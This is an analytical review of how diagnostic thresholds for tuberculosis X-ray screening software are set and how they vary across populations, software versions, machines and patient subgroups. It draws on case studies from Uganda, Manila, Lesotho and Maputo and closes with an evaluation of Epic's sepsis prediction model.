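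The Ho Chi Minh City programme got a high threshold even though it screened people in the community. This is probably due in part to how its archive was built. A radiologist read each X-ray on the day, and the programme asked for sputum mainly when the image looked abnormal, so only 65 people with a normal reading had a valid test result. Most people who had TB but a normal-looking X-ray are therefore missing, and they are the ones with low scores. The archive also relied on Xpert alone to identify TB. In the South African sample, 61 of the 258 people with TB had a positive culture but no positive Xpert result, and the Vietnamese method would have counted them as healthy.

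The two Lesotho rows give different thresholds for the same survey, software version and sensitivity target because the analysts made different choices about whom to include. Nzimande and colleagues used only people with laboratory results, while the second analysis tried several ways of accounting for people who never gave sputum.

Leaving people untested affects estimates of both sensitivity and specificity. Qin and colleagues write that both of their estimates are probably too high. They are surely right about sensitivity, because their sample excludes anyone with TB who had no symptoms and a clear X-ray. Their specificity estimate is more likely too low, because the survey also left out many healthy people with low scores. Codlin and colleagues and Nzimande and colleagues both expect their own samples to underestimate specificity. In Uganda, Sung and colleagues estimated accuracy for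 everybody screened and found higher specificity than earlier studies had.

A threshold set on archived X-rays therefore depends partly on the patients and partly on which of them gave sputum, and both still affect the number when someone else uses it.

### The same comparison across several countries

Archives from a single country can't separate these influences, so studies that apply one method in several countries are more informative. In *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison*, Worodria, Castro and colleagues (2026) ran seven products on the X-rays of 3,901 adults in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam. All the patients had come to an outpatient clinic after at least two weeks of coughing, so the study covers only triage.

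At 90% sensitivity, specificity ranged from 30.9% for the weakest product to 73.5% for CAD4TB. qXR and INSIGHT CXR also exceeded WHO's 70% target for a triage test. CAD4TB was the best of seven products in this study, but in the South African survey it ranked seventh of 12, with a specificity of 56%. So product rankings may carry over between settings no better than thresholds do. A ministry that relies on a clinic study to pick a product for village screening may choose the wrong one.

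With one threshold for everybody, accuracy varied between countries and between groups of patients. Separate thresholds reduced the variation, except among people with HIV, people aged 50 and over and people who had had TB before. A threshold chosen to give 90% sensitivity in a group will do so in that group's own data by construction, so specificity is the better measure of the improvement elsewhere. In the three exceptions, moving the threshold doesn't help enough because the scores of people with and without TB overlap too much.

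An older pooled analysis supports this. In *Chest X-ray Analysis With Deep Learning-Based Software as a Triage Test*, Tavaziva and colleagues (2022) collected the X-rays and records of 3,727 people from four studies and ran three software products on all the X-rays. Everyone had gone to a health service with symptoms, and 645 had confirmed TB. The same threshold gave a different sensitivity and specificity in each study, so performance varies among triage clinics as well as between screening and triage.

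Tavaziva and colleagues conclude that users need thresholds from their own patients, separately by HIV status and by whether a microscope shows bacteria in the sputum. Clinics can apply separate thresholds by HIV status where people know theirs. They cannot choose an individual's threshold by microscopy result, because they would need the sputum result before deciding whether to ask for sputum. A clinic can instead find out how common mild disease is among its patients and choose one threshold with that in mind.

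### New versions and different X-ray machines

Thresholds can also change between software versions, even when the patients stay the same. *CAD4TB software updates* (Fehr, Gunda and colleagues, 2023) compared three successive versions of CAD4TB on X-rays from a community screening programme in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa. Versions 5, 6 and 7 had almost the same AUC, between 0.78 and 0.80, but their best thresholds were 40, 47 and 20. These thresholds were chosen to match a radiologist, who found about 81% of the cases, so they are not comparable with thresholds for 90% sensitivity.

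Nzimande and colleagues compared versions 6 and 7 on their 6,524 people and found that the AUC rose from 0.83 with version 6 to 0.87 with version 7. At 90% sensitivity, specificity rose from about 55% to 65%. The threshold needed for that sensitivity fell from 52 to about 21.

A programme that updates the software but keeps its old threshold can overload the laboratory or miss more cases. In the data of Nzimande and colleagues, three-quarters of everybody scored 45 or more on version 6. A programme that moved from version 5 to version 6 and kept its threshold at 40 would therefore have sent more than three-quarters of these people for a test, and the laboratory would have complained within days. On version 7, about a quarter of the people with TB scored below 42, so a programme that moved from version 6 to version 7 and kept its threshold at 52 would have missed more than a quarter of its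 cases instead of a tenth. Nobody would have had a reason to complain, because the laboratory would have had less work.

Small changes to version 6's threshold also have large effects because its scores are bunched together. An earlier paper on the KwaZulu-Natal programme, *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*, reports that raising the threshold from 47 to 48 cut sensitivity from 82.8% to 76.8% and raised specificity from 62.6% to 68.0%. A one-point change matters much less on version 7.

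In *Evaluation of C-Reactive Protein and Computer-Aided Analysis of Chest X-rays*, Bosman, Ayakaka and colleagues (2024) point out a weakness in the KwaZulu-Natal comparison. The programme had used an older version's score to decide whom to ask for sputum. If that version scored a person with TB low, they could easily go untested, and version 7 would get no credit for scoring them high. This may be why the study found no gain from version 7 when others did. In *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, the AUC rose from 0.82 for version 6 to 0.90 for version 7.

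Some updates don't shift the threshold. The same comparison found that qXR's AUC improved from 0.87 in version 2 to 0.91 in version 3, while sensitivity at any threshold up to 75 out of 100 stayed about the same. A programme that kept its old qXR threshold in that range would have found about as many cases as before. But nobody could have known this from the version number, and only the developer can compare the two versions before release.

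The X-ray machine may also affect the threshold. Nzimande and colleagues found that the version 7 threshold for 90% sensitivity ranged from 7 with one machine to 39 with another. But only 17 people with TB were X-rayed on the machine with the threshold of 39. To keep sensitivity near 90%, the software can miss only one or two of them, so the threshold depends on the scores of two or three people. Also, every South African in the study was X-rayed on the same make of machine and nobody in Lesotho was, so a difference between the two countries could equally be due to the machines.

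Codlin and colleagues had larger groups, with about 500 people on each of two machines. Two of the seven best products did significantly worse on one machine than on the other. ChestEye's AUC was 0.65 against 0.77, and the AUC of Genki, an Indian product, was 0.72 against 0.81. All seven developers had described their software as working with any machine. But the patient groups may have differed, since 104 of the 539 people X-rayed on one machine had TB, compared with 29 of the 493 on the other. Settling the matter would require X-raying the same people on both machines, which can't be done with stored X-rays.

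### Earlier tuberculosis, age and sex

The evidence is most consistent for people who have had TB before. In the South African survey, qXR needed a threshold of 0.34 to reach 90% sensitivity in this group, compared with 0.14 in people without earlier TB. Even with separate thresholds, specificity was 33% in people with earlier TB and 66% in people without it, so two-thirds of those who had recovered and did not have TB again would still be sent for a test. The 33% comes from 106 people, so the true figure could plausibly be from 24% to 43%, which is poor throughout.

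In Viet Nam, six of the seven best products had a significantly lower AUC in people who had had TB before than in people who had not. qXR's AUC was 0.73 against 0.86, and ChestEye's was 0.63 against 0.79. Codlin and colleagues note that some of the apparent error may come from the Xpert test rather than the software, because Xpert can stay positive for many months after successful treatment. Scott and colleagues found a smaller gap with CAD4TB, 0.77 against 0.84.

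Nzimande and colleagues give the fullest set of thresholds. The table shows which CAD4TB version 7 threshold meets WHO's 90% sensitivity target and which meets its 70% specificity target.

| Group | People with TB | AUC | Threshold for 90% sensitivity | Threshold for 70% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier TB | 230 | 0.89 | 16 | 21 |
| Earlier TB | 58 | 0.76 | 38 | 61 |
| Age 15–34 | 78 | 0.92 | 19 | 12 |
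| Age 35–59 | 122 | 0.88 | 22 | 26 |
| Age 60 and over | 88 | 0.79 | 19 | 38 |
| Women | 97 | 0.86 | 7 | 18 |
| Men | 191 | 0.86 | 29 | 34 |
| Without HIV | 143 | 0.86 | 9 | 25 |
| With HIV | 122 | 0.87 | 29 | 29 |

The fourth column gives the highest threshold at which sensitivity is at least 90%, and the fifth gives the lowest at which specificity is at least 70%. A single threshold can meet both targets only if the fourth number is at least as large as the fifth. For people under 35, any threshold from 12 to 19 meets both. For people who have had TB before, no threshold does, because it would have to be at most 38 for sensitivity and at least 61 for specificity.

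Whether a programme needs to adjust its threshold for age depends on its aim. The threshold for 90% sensitivity is about 20 in all three age groups, so a programme that aims only for sensitivity can use the same threshold for everyone, though it will send many more healthy older people for tests. A programme that must keep specificity at 70% has to raise the threshold from 12 for the youngest group to 38 for the oldest, and will miss more cases among older people. Accuracy falls with age in most of the archives. In the South African comparison, 11 of the 12 products did better in people under 35 than in people of 55 and over. Scott and colleagues report an AUC of 0.76 above the age of 55 and 0.85 below. Codlin and colleagues found a significant difference for only two of seven products, but 72% of their sample was 55 or over, which left few younger people for comparison.

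The figures for women and men are harder to turn into a rule. The AUC is the same for both, but reaching the same sensitivity took a threshold of 7 for women and 29 for men, presumably because women's disease was milder or less visible. A policy of equal sensitivity would therefore set a much lower threshold for women. The 2% rule that Sung and colleagues applied in Uganda instead gave older women the highest threshold of any group, because TB is rarer among them. Both policies are defensible, and they move women's threshold in opposite directions. An evaluator can publish both thresholds, but choosing between them involves judgments about fairness and money that can't be settled with archived X-rays.

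### HIV

The evidence on HIV is mixed. Scott and colleagues found that CAD4TB had an AUC of 0.76 in people with HIV and 0.85 in the others, a statistically significant difference. Tavaziva and colleagues found the 13-point loss of sensitivity mentioned earlier, which affected CAD4TB version 6 and qXR version 2 but not Lunit's product. Qin and colleagues found generally lower AUCs in people with HIV, but none of the differences were statistically significant. Nzimande and colleagues found no loss with CAD4TB version 7 (0.87 against 0.86), and the earlier paper from KwaZulu-Natal also found that HIV had no effect on CAD4TB's performance.

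Qin and colleagues suggest better software as one possible explanation, since early versions of CAD4TB had done clearly worse in people with HIV. It can't be the full explanation, because Scott and colleagues also used version 7.

The South African comparison may also have been too small to detect a difference in sensitivity by HIV status. It had 65 people with both TB and HIV and 150 with TB alone, and it used a very strict standard for statistical significance because it tested so many products. If the true sensitivity is 90% without HIV and 77% with it, about the gap that Tavaziva and colleagues measured, a rough calculation suggests that such a study would miss the difference about seven times out of ten. Scott and colleagues had 141 people with both diseases and did find a difference, although some of the patients were the same.

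How early in their illness people get tested could also produce opposite results in different places. If people with HIV visit clinics regularly and get tested early, their TB will be milder and score lower than other people's. If the people with HIV in an archive came to a clinic with symptoms while most of the others came from a household survey, the people with HIV may well score higher. In the data of Nzimande and colleagues, the threshold was 29 for people with HIV and 9 for people without it, which would fit this second pattern if a larger share of the people with HIV than of the others came from the clinics.

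Although the cause is uncertain, it is clearer that a programme with many HIV-positive clients needs its own measurement. The HIV effect is reversed in one archive, so a correction from the literature could increase the error. The programme may find, as Worodria and colleagues did, that no threshold is good enough for these clients.

### Adding patient data to the score

Clinics usually know something useful about the people for whom thresholds work worst. In *Breaking the threshold*, Geric, Tavaziva and colleagues (2024) used this information and dropped the single cut-off. They pooled data on 4,733 people from four studies, 805 of whom had TB, and used logistic regression to estimate each person's probability of disease from their CAD score, study site, age, sex, HIV status and earlier TB. They built separate models for two commercial products, which they call A and B.

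At 90% sensitivity, specificity rose from 71% to 75% for product A and from 69% to 75% for product B. In a clinic with 1,000 such patients, about 830 of whom don't have TB, this avoids 33 to 50 unnecessary tests. The gain takes little effort, since a nurse can collect the extra facts in a minute. It is modest, which is consistent with the small improvement from separate age and sex thresholds in Uganda.

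The formula includes study site, so some of the gain may come from adjusting to each site, which a local threshold would also do. A clinic outside the four studies has no value to enter for its site until it has collected scores and laboratory results from its own patients. Missing HIV status is a smaller but common obstacle to using the formula. In the South African sample, 19% of people had no known status, so a formula that requires it needs a rule for handling them.

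## Setting thresholds in working screening programmes

A screening team has to set a threshold before it has any laboratory results of its own. A threshold based on another country's X-rays can be badly wrong, so the team must decide how much work to put into finding a better one. The options range from accepting the developer's default to testing thousands of people before relying on the software.

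### What a full local study takes

WHO's 2021 toolkit describes a thorough way to set a local threshold. It contains a guide to study design, a template protocol that a programme can adapt for its ethics committee, and an online tool that tabulates sensitivity, specificity and cost at every threshold from the study's data. It is meant for programmes that have already chosen a CAD product, so the study only has to find the threshold.

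In the cross-sectional design, the programme enrols everyone aged 15 and over who comes for screening during the study period. It X-rays them all and tests their sputum, whatever their score. The results describe the people the programme will screen and show how common TB is among them. The drawback is that the design needs many participants.

That number depends on how precisely the programme wants to know the sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is *s* and the study includes *n* people with TB, the estimate will fall within 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*) of the truth about 95 times in 100. WHO accepts an error of five percentage points. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives:

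*n* = 1.96² × *s* × (1 − *s*) / 0.05²

For a sensitivity of 90%, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or 138 people with TB. To find them, the programme has to test 138 / π people, where π is the prevalence. That means 6,900 people at a prevalence of 2% and 27,600 at 0.5%.

| Expected sensitivity | People with TB needed | People to test at 0.5% prevalence | At 2% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 138 | 27,600 | 6,900 | 920 |
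| 80% | 246 | 49,200 | 12,300 | 1,640 |
| 70% | 323 | 64,600 | 16,150 | 2,154 |

A clinic that sorts patients with symptoms can recruit 920 people, but a village programme may not be able to recruit 27,600, and WHO warns that the design may be unsuitable where prevalence is below 1%. Even with the full sample, the threshold depends on few people. The highest threshold that catches at least 90% of 138 TB cases can miss 13, so it equals the 14th-lowest score among the 138.

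WHO suggests budgeting $13 for each Xpert test, which comes to about $90,000 for 6,900 people and $359,000 for 27,600, excluding the study manager's pay. Time may be the bigger obstacle. In WHO's worked example, each site can process ten tests a day on 20 days a month. At that rate, two sites would need 17 months to test 6,900 people and nearly six years to test 27,600. The developer would probably replace the software more than once during the longer study.

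The case-control design needs far fewer people. The programme runs the software on X-rays from 138 people it already knows have TB and 138 it knows do not. The laboratory may have done most of the testing years earlier. The easiest records to find are those of TB clinic patients, but a threshold set on them would be too high for outreach. WHO therefore rules out clinic records for a screening study and points programmes to recent prevalence surveys instead.

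Each subgroup that gets a separate threshold needs a full sample. To set thresholds for people with and without HIV, a case-control study at 90% sensitivity needs 138 TB cases and 138 non-cases in each group, or 552 people in total. A cross-sectional study has to test people until it finds enough cases. If a quarter of the people with TB also have HIV, as in the South African survey sample, the study needs 552 cases to include 138 with HIV. At 2% prevalence, that means testing 27,600 people. WHO also expects a country to run separate studies for very different settings, such as a city hospital, a mine and a rural district.

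Programmes can reuse some of this work. WHO's template consent procedure asks people to let the programme reuse their anonymised X-rays when the developer updates the software. A programme that keeps the images and laboratory results together can then set the threshold for a new version without testing anyone again. WHO also advises countries that plan to buy CAD to start collecting X-rays and results beforehand. It gives this advice only for setting the threshold, but the ministry could also use the same data to find out which product works best on the country's own patients before it signs a contract. Since the labelled X-rays are by far the most expensive part, it seems a waste to use them only after choosing a product.

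The online tool calculates the cost of every unnecessary test but, as WHO acknowledges, assigns no cost to a missed case. In WHO's invented example of a prison service with about 3,000 cases, a threshold of 10 misses 14 cases and costs $614 per case found. A threshold of 99 misses 93% of cases but costs only $327 per case found, so a manager who went by cost per case would choose it.

### Cheaper ways to choose

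Creswell, Vo and colleagues (2023) compiled the experience of CAD users in nine countries where TB is common in *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software*. They say full studies take too much time and money to be practical. Such studies can delay the use of the software, and programmes would have to repeat them whenever the population, product or version changed. The evidence is users' accounts rather than measurements, and several of the authors work for organisations that promote or use CAD, but the sample sizes above support their view that full studies are impractical.

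In its training module on thresholds, the Stop TB Partnership lists four strategies, with the WHO study as the most demanding.

| Strategy | What the programme does | Laboratory results it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Set and forget | Takes a threshold from the developer, a publication or an earlier project, and keeps it | None |
| Reactive adjustment | Starts the same way, then moves the threshold in small steps when results look bad | From people above the threshold, and some below it |
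| Iterative calibration | Fixes a target, tests a sample of people, recalculates the threshold, and repeats with all the data so far until it meets the target | From people above the threshold, or from everyone sampled if the target is a sensitivity |
| Full calibration study | Follows the WHO toolkit | From everyone in the study |

The Stop TB Partnership's practical guide does not generally recommend "set and forget", but accepts it as a compromise for programmes without the resources for anything else. It would work if the programme's population resembled the one used to set the borrowed threshold, but a programme without data cannot know whether it does.

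For reactive adjustment, the guide suggests lowering the threshold by 0.05 to 0.1 if many people with low scores turn out to have TB, and raising it if too few tests come back positive. Needless tests are much easier to notice than missed cases, so a programme that reacts to what it notices will tend to raise its threshold.

Iterative calibration, which researchers at Google developed with the Partnership, lets a programme detect missed cases if the target is a given sensitivity, because the programme then tests a sample of people at every score. If the target is to save a given share of tests, the programme can skip testing people with low scores, and then it still cannot detect the cases it misses among them. The method needs a good statistician and was still in pilot testing in late 2023.

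Some programmes in the nine countries briefly ran the software alongside a radiologist and took sputum from anyone either flagged. If none of the people flagged only by the radiologist have TB, the software is catching every case the radiologist catches. The method can't reveal cases that both miss. It also needs a radiologist, and in 2022 the public sector of Adamawa State in Nigeria had two for about 4.5 million people. Users in several countries valued being able to raise the threshold when the laboratory was full and lower it when there was room, even within one campaign. Radiologists sometimes found it hard to adjust their own judgement in this way.

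According to the training module, programmes that buy CAD4TB through the Partnership's procurement arm can also have its developer, Delft Imaging, analyse up to 200 of their X-rays, 100 from people with TB and 100 "normal" ones, and recommend a threshold. With 100 TB cases, an estimated sensitivity of 90% could be off by about six points either way, which is only slightly worse than in the WHO study. If "normal" means healthy lungs, however, the sample leaves out people with old scars or other lung disease, and the software will look more specific than it is. Delft offers the analysis only once, so a programme whose population changes has to find another method.

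### Uganda: how much depends on the untested

Sung and colleagues had enough laboratory capacity to use a very low threshold. Between June 2022 and March 2024 they screened 52,835 people in tents set up in markets, at transport hubs and near health centres around Kampala. They used qXR version 3.2 and asked for sputum from anyone who scored above the threshold, whether or not they had symptoms. They started at the developer's threshold of 0.5, then lowered it to 0.2 after a month and to 0.1 after another four months.

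At the default threshold of 0.5, the estimated sensitivity was 79.1% and the specificity 94.8%. At 0.1, the sensitivity was 89.9% and the specificity 83.6%. The default therefore misses about a fifth of cases, twice as many as the lower threshold. Whether 0.5 is a bad default depends on the programme's testing budget. People who scored between 0.1 and 0.49 had a little over a 1% chance of TB, so finding one case among them took nearly 100 tests. A programme willing to do 50 tests per case would stay near 0.5 for most people, while one willing to do 100 would use thresholds from 0.11 for younger men to 0.44 for older women.

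These sensitivities also depend on an assumption, because the team did not ask for sputum from the roughly 83% of people screened who scored below 0.1. Sung and colleagues assumed that 0.1% of this group would have tested positive, which fits data from a Ugandan study that tested everybody. They then repeated the calculation with 0.3%, the estimated national prevalence.

| Assumed share of people below 0.1 who have TB | Sensitivity at 0.5 | Sensitivity at 0.1 | AUC |
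|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 79.1% | 89.9% | 0.92 |
| 0.3% | 65.6% | 74.5% | 0.83 |

A change of 0.2 percentage points causes such a large drop because it applies to a very large group of people. Under the first assumption, there is about one hidden case for every nine that score 0.1 or more, so the software finds nine out of ten, or 90%. If the hidden cases triple, it finds nine out of twelve, or 75%.

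The lower figure is probably too pessimistic, since people with clear X-rays should have less TB than the country as a whole, but it could be right. The team set up its community sites where it expected a lot of TB, and 0.8% of people who scored between 0.1 and 0.2 had a positive test. Testing 5,000 people with scores below 0.1 would largely settle the question, because it should produce about 15 positive results if the lower figure is right and about five if the higher one is. At WHO's price that would cost $65,000. Many programmes would understandably rather spend the money on people with higher scores, but that would leave the question open.

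Next to this, the gain of about two points from separate thresholds by age and sex is small. The difference (76.9% against 75.0%) only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), and the difference at lower thresholds (85.1% against 83.5%) could easily be due to chance. Sung and colleagues also chose the thresholds and measured their accuracy on the same people, which tends to make the more complicated option look better than it is. Two extra cases per hundred are still worth having when they require no additional tests, and any programme knows its clients' age and sex. But a programme with limited time would do better to find out what it misses below its threshold.

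### Manila: a threshold that fits the laboratory

The most detailed account of a programme that set its threshold without a formal study comes from Tondo, a crowded and very poor district of Manila. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) introduced version 7 of CAD4TB there in late 2022, on a truck that went out about three times a week.

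Before the software arrived, radiologists on the truck had referred 224 of 641 people, or 35%, for an Xpert test. The team ran the software on the same people's X-rays and ranked the scores. The 224th-highest was 27.03, so a threshold of 27 would have referred as many people as the radiologists had. The team started slightly lower, at 25, as a precaution. Matching the number of referrals kept the laboratory's workload familiar and helped staff accept the software, but it did not ensure that the software referred the same people or found the same cases.

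Laboratory capacity was the other limit. The laboratory could take 30 samples a day from the truck, which screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most 35% of them. In the first two weeks it referred 33 of 88 people, or 37.5%. The team raised the threshold to 28, at which 29 of the 88 would have been referred, and kept it there for nearly eight months. MSF also increased laboratory capacity by buying two more Xpert machines and hiring technicians to run them.

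In July 2023 the team looked at the test results by score. Of 473 samples from people who scored 28 to 31, seven were positive (1.5%). Of 347 from people who scored 32 to 35, twelve were positive (3.5%). The team then raised the threshold to 32. Carnimeo and colleagues also report how many tests higher thresholds would have avoided and how many positive results they would have missed.

| Raising the threshold | Tests saved | Known cases lost | Tests saved per case lost |
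|---|---|---|---|
| From 28 to 32 | 402 | 7 | 57 |
| From 32 to 40 | 561 | 19 | 30 |
| From 40 to 50 | 401 | 23 | 17 |
| From 50 to 60 | 215 | 39 | 6 |

The team never states how many tests it considers a case worth, but a threshold of 32 is almost exactly what a programme willing to do 50 tests per case would have chosen. The manufacturer's recommended threshold, which Carnimeo and colleagues give as 60, would have missed 88 of the 340 known cases (26%). However, the South African and Bangladeshi evaluations took the default for the same version to be 50.

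A programme that sets its threshold by the number of tests per case needs to know how often people who score just above the threshold turn out to have TB, but not its sensitivity. It learns this share from samples it is already testing. If the share is well below the minimum it accepts, it should raise the threshold, and if the share is well above, it should lower the threshold and check again.

The programme can't know the sensitivity of its threshold, because the team took sputum only from people who scored above it or had symptoms such as a long cough or night sweats. People with TB but a low score and no symptoms went untested, and in the country's 2016 survey 26% of the people with TB had no symptoms. Carnimeo and colleagues report sensitivities of 96% and 97% for thresholds of 28 and 32, but these are shares of the cases the programme found. A higher threshold can't detect a larger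 share of the same patients, so the two figures can't both be sensitivities in the ordinary sense.

While the threshold was 28, the software referred 2,608 people, 392 of whom tested positive, and scored 5,386 below it. By a rough calculation, if 0.5% of those 5,386 people had TB, the software missed 27 cases and its sensitivity was 94%. If 2% had TB, it missed 108 and its sensitivity was 78%. The programme's records would look nearly the same in both cases.

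Routine totals are also hard to interpret because a manager might blame a new threshold for a fall that was mostly due to something else. After the threshold changed to 32, the share of screened people with a positive test fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. The seven lost cases were 2% of the total, enough to lower the share only to 4.8%. The rest of the fall must have another cause, perhaps the truck's move to neighbourhoods with less TB.

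Staff disliked lowering the sensitivity at first but accepted it when they saw how few cases were found among people with low scores. Some still distrusted the software when it scored an X-ray as normal but they could see something on it. The radiologist on site could overrule the software. In a companion interview study by Carnimeo and others, *Implementing computer-aided detection for TB active case finding* (2026), project managers and staff stressed that they had to understand the software's limits before they could plan around them and set thresholds.

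### Lesotho: reusing a national survey

A country that has recently surveyed its population for TB already has X-rays and laboratory results from thousands of people who did not come to a clinic. *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms* (Vanobberghen, Keter and colleagues, 2024) used Lesotho's 2019 survey to choose a CAD4TB version 7 threshold for a clinical trial. The survey teams had asked for sputum only from people with symptoms or a suspicious X-ray, so 11,856 of the 17,070 people with usable data had no definite result. Of the other 5,214, 142 tested positive.

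Vanobberghen and colleagues tried six ways of handling the people without a result. For each, the table gives the accuracy at a threshold of 13 and the implied share of people with TB.

| People without a laboratory result | Sensitivity | Specificity | Implied prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them all out | 90.1% | 55.4% | 2.7% |
| Count them all as healthy | 90.1% | 74.2% | 0.83% |
| Count those who did not qualify for a test as healthy, leave out the rest | 90.1% | 74.9% | 0.87% |
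| Estimate everyone's status from their other data | 79.2% | 74.3% | 1.1% |
| Count those who did not qualify as healthy, estimate the rest | 89.7% | 74.2% | 0.89% |
| Use a model that treats every test, including the laboratory's, as fallible | 83.2% | 74.9% | 1.2% |

Leaving out people without a result is the worst choice, because it makes the software look far less specific than it is. The team's best estimate of the prevalence was 0.97%. It chose to count everyone without a result as healthy, which needs no special statistics. The team calculated that this method missed about five cases among the people who did not qualify for a test, which overstated the sensitivity by at most four percentage points.

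The assumption was safer in Lesotho than it would be in many places. The survey's clinicians had instructions to flag anything doubtful, and they flagged 28% of the X-rays. A central radiologist reread 4,035 of the flagged images and agreed with the flag on only 419. The untested people had therefore been cleared by unusually cautious clinicians. Where the readers who decide who gives sputum flag fewer X-rays, more people with tuberculosis go home untested, and the simple method will overstate sensitivity by more.

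Scott and colleagues appear to cite this analysis for their Lesotho threshold of 9. Sensitivity is 90.1% at both 9 and 13, because none of the 142 people with TB would be classified differently at the two thresholds. Specificity rises from 67.7% at 9 to 74.2% at 13, which makes 13 the better choice.

A national survey of 17,070 people produced 142 cases, four more than WHO's minimum for a single threshold. Only 39 of them were known to have HIV and 28 had had TB before, far too few to set separate thresholds for those groups. The result applies to outreach in the general population and is weak evidence about prisons or hospital clinics. Still, running the software on existing images costs very little and is probably the best place to start for a country with such a survey.

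### Maputo: a default left in place

Mozambique's national TB programme adopted qXR's default threshold of 0.5 for use until it could calibrate the software locally. A preprint, *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* (2026), reports results from a Maputo referral clinic for people with advanced HIV disease. Version 4.0 of the software read X-rays from 238 patients, and doctors diagnosed TB in 116 of them. The software had scored 58 of those 116 at 0.5 or more, a sensitivity of 50%. Its specificity was 92%.

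The 50% is uncertain because most of the diagnoses rested on the doctors' judgement, and the laboratory had confirmed only 24 of the 116. The software flagged 13 of those 24, or 54%, which is about the same but comes from very few people. Doctors also saw the software's result before they decided, so a high score probably made a diagnosis more likely, which would make the software look better than it was. If they treated some people who did not have TB, that would make it look worse.

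The preprint suggests that a lower threshold might help and calls for a study to find out, but judging by its own figures, the benefit would probably be limited. Of the 58 patients whom the software missed, 43 had an X-ray that it classed as normal, typically with a score below 0.1. Referring everyone with any abnormality would have caught the other 15 and raised the sensitivity to 63%, still far below 90%, with a specificity of 82%. No threshold can solve most of the problem at this clinic, as with the stored images where the scores of people with HIV overlapped too much. Doctors probably caught the 58 only because the clinic also used Xpert and a urine test for TB.

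A national default threshold can thus hide a serious failure in one group even if it suits the population as a whole. This failure was noticed only because a clinic kept good records, and even there only 238 of 487 new patients had a CAD reading, because of staff shortages and a poor connection between the X-ray machine and the software.

### Who has the staff and the data

Most national programmes would struggle to do what these teams did. In *Policies, practices, opportunities and challenges for tuberculosis screening*, Macpherson, Miller and colleagues (2025) surveyed the programmes of countries that report more than 1,000 TB cases a year. Sixty of the 123 countries replied, and they account for 82% of the world's TB. Of the 57 that did any screening, 22 (39%) collected all seven figures that WHO recommends for monitoring it. Five of the 19 countries with the highest burden collected all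 seven.

Programmes tend to record the end of the screening process better than the beginning. Macpherson and colleagues found that 89% recorded how many people they diagnosed but only 49% recorded how many were eligible for screening. Even all seven figures, which count people at each stage from eligibility to the end of treatment, would not be enough to choose a threshold. That requires each person's score matched with their laboratory result.

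The survey dates from the winter of 2021–22, soon after WHO first recommended CAD. At that time, 14 of the 42 countries that screened with X-rays used the software, and 11 of 55 had not heard of it. One official answered for each country, and the countries that did not reply may well have weaker systems than those that did. A later survey of the 30 countries with the most TB, which WHO commissioned in 2024, suggests that screening has grown since then. According to *Global status of policies and practices for systematic TB screening*, national data systems still need strengthening before anyone can evaluate the results.

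*TB elimination in Southern Africa*, a 2025 overview, notes that many agencies introduced digital X-ray screening in South Africa, with a growing number of software products, which has made it difficult to agree on a standard procedure. The machines have also screened fewer people than their vendors predicted, so the cases needed to set a threshold accumulate more slowly.

None of the four country studies above came from a national programme working alone. Researchers from Johns Hopkins University and a Ugandan institute ran the screening around Kampala. MSF and its research centre, Epicentre, worked with Manila's health department. The Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute led the Lesotho analysis with a Dutch university hospital, one of whose researchers receives royalties from CAD4TB's developer. An international training organisation runs the clinic in Maputo. Published studies come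 from places that have researchers, so this is weak evidence that programmes can't manage alone. The Manila method needs little more than a spreadsheet with every person's score, whether the laboratory tested them, and the result, though a programme that sends only monthly totals to the capital can't use even that.

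## Other clinical software observed in hospitals

Threshold problems in tuberculosis screening might come from thin staffing and missing laboratory results rather than from the software. Hospitals in rich countries can help test this explanation because their electronic records hold each patient's score and outcome. As with TB, the right threshold differed between sites for sepsis-prediction models in American hospitals and for mammogram-reading AI tested in European breast-screening services. At some hospitals, a sepsis model performed so poorly on their patients that no threshold could have made it useful.

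### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that damages the organs. It causes a third of hospital deaths in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), and its early symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model with little independent testing.

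In 2021 a University of Michigan team published an evaluation of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at its own hospital. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays and caught 33% of the sepsis cases. Alerts for a random 18% of stays would have caught 18%, so the model beat chance, but not by much. An alert could help most when doctors had not given a sepsis patient antibiotics in time, but the patients the model flagged in that group made up only 7% of all sepsis patients.

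Part of the gap came from the reference standard, because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the study's authors, who said Epic's analysis was not wrong but its definition of sepsis was imprecise and had little clinical meaning. Sepsis has no equivalent of sputum culture, which TB evaluators can at least argue over, so a developer and a hospital can both measure the same model honestly and get very different AUCs.

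A second Michigan team measured how the model's accuracy changed with the timing of its predictions. Over the whole stay, the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*. That fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before a blood culture was ordered. These numbers appear to be AUCs, and an AUC of 0.53 is barely better than chance. The likely reason is that doctors who suspect sepsis order cultures and start antibiotics, and the model uses those orders as inputs, so much of its apparent accuracy came from the doctors' own suspicion. A chest X-ray taken in a van contains no record of a doctor's suspicion, so TB software is much less exposed to this problem.

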